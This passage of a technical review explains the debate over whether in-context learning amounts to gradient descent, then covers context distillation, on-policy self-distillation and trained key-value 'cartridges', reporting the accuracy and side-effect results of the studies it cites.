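- The transformers in the supporting experiments trained on the same kind of problem that they later solved from a prompt. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) also describes the evidence as coming from models trained on random regression problems. Language models learn to use examples without such training.
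- The regression construction needs very particular weights. At LLaMA's size, over 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices would have to be zero, and the real matrices are far denser.
- The construction's step size depends on the number of examples, and nothing explains how a model would set it.
- GPT-J's ability to learn from examples stayed fairly steady over a stretch of its training while its weights kept changing, so the ability can't depend on one exact setting.
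- Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, but models are sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt.

Shen and colleagues also compared prompting with gradient descent on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model. They found that the two methods changed the model's output probabilities differently, and they regard the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

The objection about zeros applies to a particular construction, and differently arranged weights might do the same calculation. The objection about order rules out full-batch gradient descent but not training on one example at a time, which does depend on order. The direct comparison is harder to dismiss, and it agrees with Confavreux and colleagues' later finding that the same examples lead to different errors when they are used in a prompt than when they are used for training.

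Dherin and colleagues' formula doesn't settle the dispute. Shen and colleagues count a training method as equivalent to a prompt only if the weights it produces work for every new question, and each of the formula's updates works for only one. Dherin and colleagues show that adding prompt tokens one by one produces a sequence of updates that can be written as gradient descent, but they point out that this is true of any sequence of additions, given a suitable loss. Their better evidence is that these updates closely resembled real fine-tuning updates on the same examples, though again only for linear regression.

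### Training a prompt into the weights

Context distillation is a practical way to make a prompt permanent. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) traces it to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021 and Snell and colleagues in 2022. As *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes it, one model plays two roles. The teacher reads the prompt and the question, and the student reads only the question. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

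KL(teacher's probabilities with the prompt, student's probabilities without it)

averaged over many questions. If the prompt makes the teacher give "Herat" a probability of 90% and "Kabul" 8%, the student learns both numbers, and not only that "Herat" is the preferred answer. In Kaplan and colleagues' method, the teacher was an earlier copy that held the model back, whereas here the teacher supplies the change.

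The choice of questions determines how widely the new behaviour applies. *Doc-to-LoRA* distinguishes distillation for one question from distillation over many, and only the second can replace a prompt in general use. Each new prompt also normally needs its own training run, which *Encode Once, Answer Many* tries to avoid with a single learned mapping.

In the older versions, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote. At test time it has to continue its own text, and an early mistake can lead to situations that its training didn't cover. On-policy distillation instead trains the student on its own answers. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) applies this to instructions and accumulated experience, and *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) applies it to worked examples and new facts.

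Shenfeld and colleagues' method has three steps:

1. The student answers a question without help.
2. The teacher, which also has a worked answer in its prompt, reads the student's answer and gives its own probabilities for each next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every token.

If the student starts to name the wrong region for an earthquake, the teacher's probabilities favour the right one at that point. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, because the student learned less from a frozen teacher and training was unstable when the teacher was an exact copy of the current student.

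The method depends on how well the model uses its prompt. On a set of chemistry questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights, but four points better for the 7-billion-weight model and seven points better for the 14-billion-weight model. It also takes about four times as long.

### How much factual accuracy survives

Shenfeld and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 on new facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, such as the Myanmar earthquake and Hurricane Melissa. These disasters happened after the model's original training data ended. The articles came to about 200,000 tokens. GPT-5 wrote training questions and answers about them, and a smaller GPT-5 model graded the results.

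| Method | Every detail right | Some right, nothing wrong | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Further pre-training on the articles | 9% | 37% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| On-policy distillation | 89% | 100% | 98% |

The indirect questions, such as "Which countries required international humanitarian aid in 2025?", don't name the events. Distillation kept nearly all the accuracy that the model had with the right article in its prompt, including on these questions.

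But the 89% depends on a teacher whose prompt contained both the article and a worked answer to each training question. When the teacher's prompt contained only the article, the strict score was 75%, lower than the score from fine-tuning on the answers. The 75% figure is more relevant to someone who has a document but no answer key, and it is 16 points below the score from putting the article in the prompt.

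### What leaks into other requests

Once a prompt is trained into the weights, it can affect answers to unrelated requests. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a student model to imitate a teacher that had a text in its prompt. The student picked up the teacher's phrasing along with the facts, and sometimes began its answers with "Based on the text..." when it had no text. Ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training mostly fixed this, though the researchers call the fix heuristic.

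They measured wider damage after training on three skills, but not after training on the disaster articles. The table gives the average score on six general tests and the score on one of them, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

| Training | Six tests, fine-tuning | Six tests, distillation | TruthfulQA, fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65.5 | 65.5 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
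| Chemistry questions | 53.4 | 64.5 | 36.8 | 46.5 |
| Using software tools | 56.0 | 65.4 | 37.5 | 47.3 |
| Medical questions | 60.2 | 65.4 | 39.8 | 47.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered TruthfulQA scores by 8 to 11 points, and distillation lowered them by about one. Shenfeld and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on the new skill, so fine-tuning with gentler settings might have lowered TruthfulQA scores less.

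They attribute the difference partly to the teacher, which stays close to the original model. On the tool-use task, a worked example in the teacher's prompt raised its success rate from 42% to 100%, but its outputs were only about half as far from the original model's, measured by KL divergence, as those of a fine-tuned model. The method also worked better when the student trained on its own answers than when it trained on a fixed set of answers from the same teacher.

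Distillation can also change how the model responds to the original prompt. *When Context Returns* (2026) reports that giving a distilled model the prompt again can make it perform worse than it does without the prompt. The model was trained to behave well without the prompt, and that objective didn't constrain its behavior when the prompt was present.

### A long document as a trained prefix

A developer can also distil a document without changing any of the model's weights, as Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) did in *Cartridges*. When a model processes a document, it stores the key and value vectors of every token so that later tokens can attend to them. For a long document, these vectors take up a lot of memory. A cartridge is a much smaller set of trained key and value vectors that replaces the stored vectors, which makes it a form of prefix-tuning.

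Eyuboglu and colleagues first trained cartridges to predict the document's text. The cartridges memorised the text almost perfectly but did badly on other kinds of question about it, much as narrowly fine-tuned models do. The researchers therefore had the model read short sections of the document and write questions and answers about them, using five types of request, such as summaries and practical uses. They then trained the cartridges by context distillation, with the section in the teacher's prompt and only the cartridge in the student's.

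On average, in tests with documents of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, cartridges matched the quality of having the document in the prompt while using 38.6 times less memory. The first-layer limit on prefixes doesn't prevent this. Méloux and Cerisara's prefixes held only a few dozen facts, but they were far shorter than cartridges and were trained on one sentence per fact.

These scores measure agreement with the document, not factual accuracy. Training a cartridge also takes much more computation than having the model read the document. Training a good one for a Llama model with 8 billion weights took about half an hour on eight high-end processors, which is worthwhile only if many people will ask about the same text.

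Eyuboglu and colleagues compared cartridges with LoRA additions that used the same amount of memory and the same training method. On LongHealth, a multiple-choice test about long medical records, the best cartridge scored 55.6% and the best LoRA 47.25%. They also tested the model on unrelated MMLU questions with each attached to it. As the cartridges grew from 0.15 to about 1 gigabyte, MMLU accuracy went from 54.7% to 54.3%, while with LoRA it fell to 45.3% at the largest size.

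The paper gives LoRA's starting score as 54.7% in one place and 60.0% in another, so the exact size of its fall is unclear. If 60.0% is the model's score with nothing attached, even a small cartridge lowers it by about five points. The largest LoRA had a rank of 1,632, far above the ranks of 2 to 64 in the experiments described earlier, so this result doesn't show that LoRA as developers normally use it would lower the score as much.

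The MMLU losses occur only while the cartridge or the LoRA addition is attached, so an operator can avoid them by leaving it off for unrelated questions.
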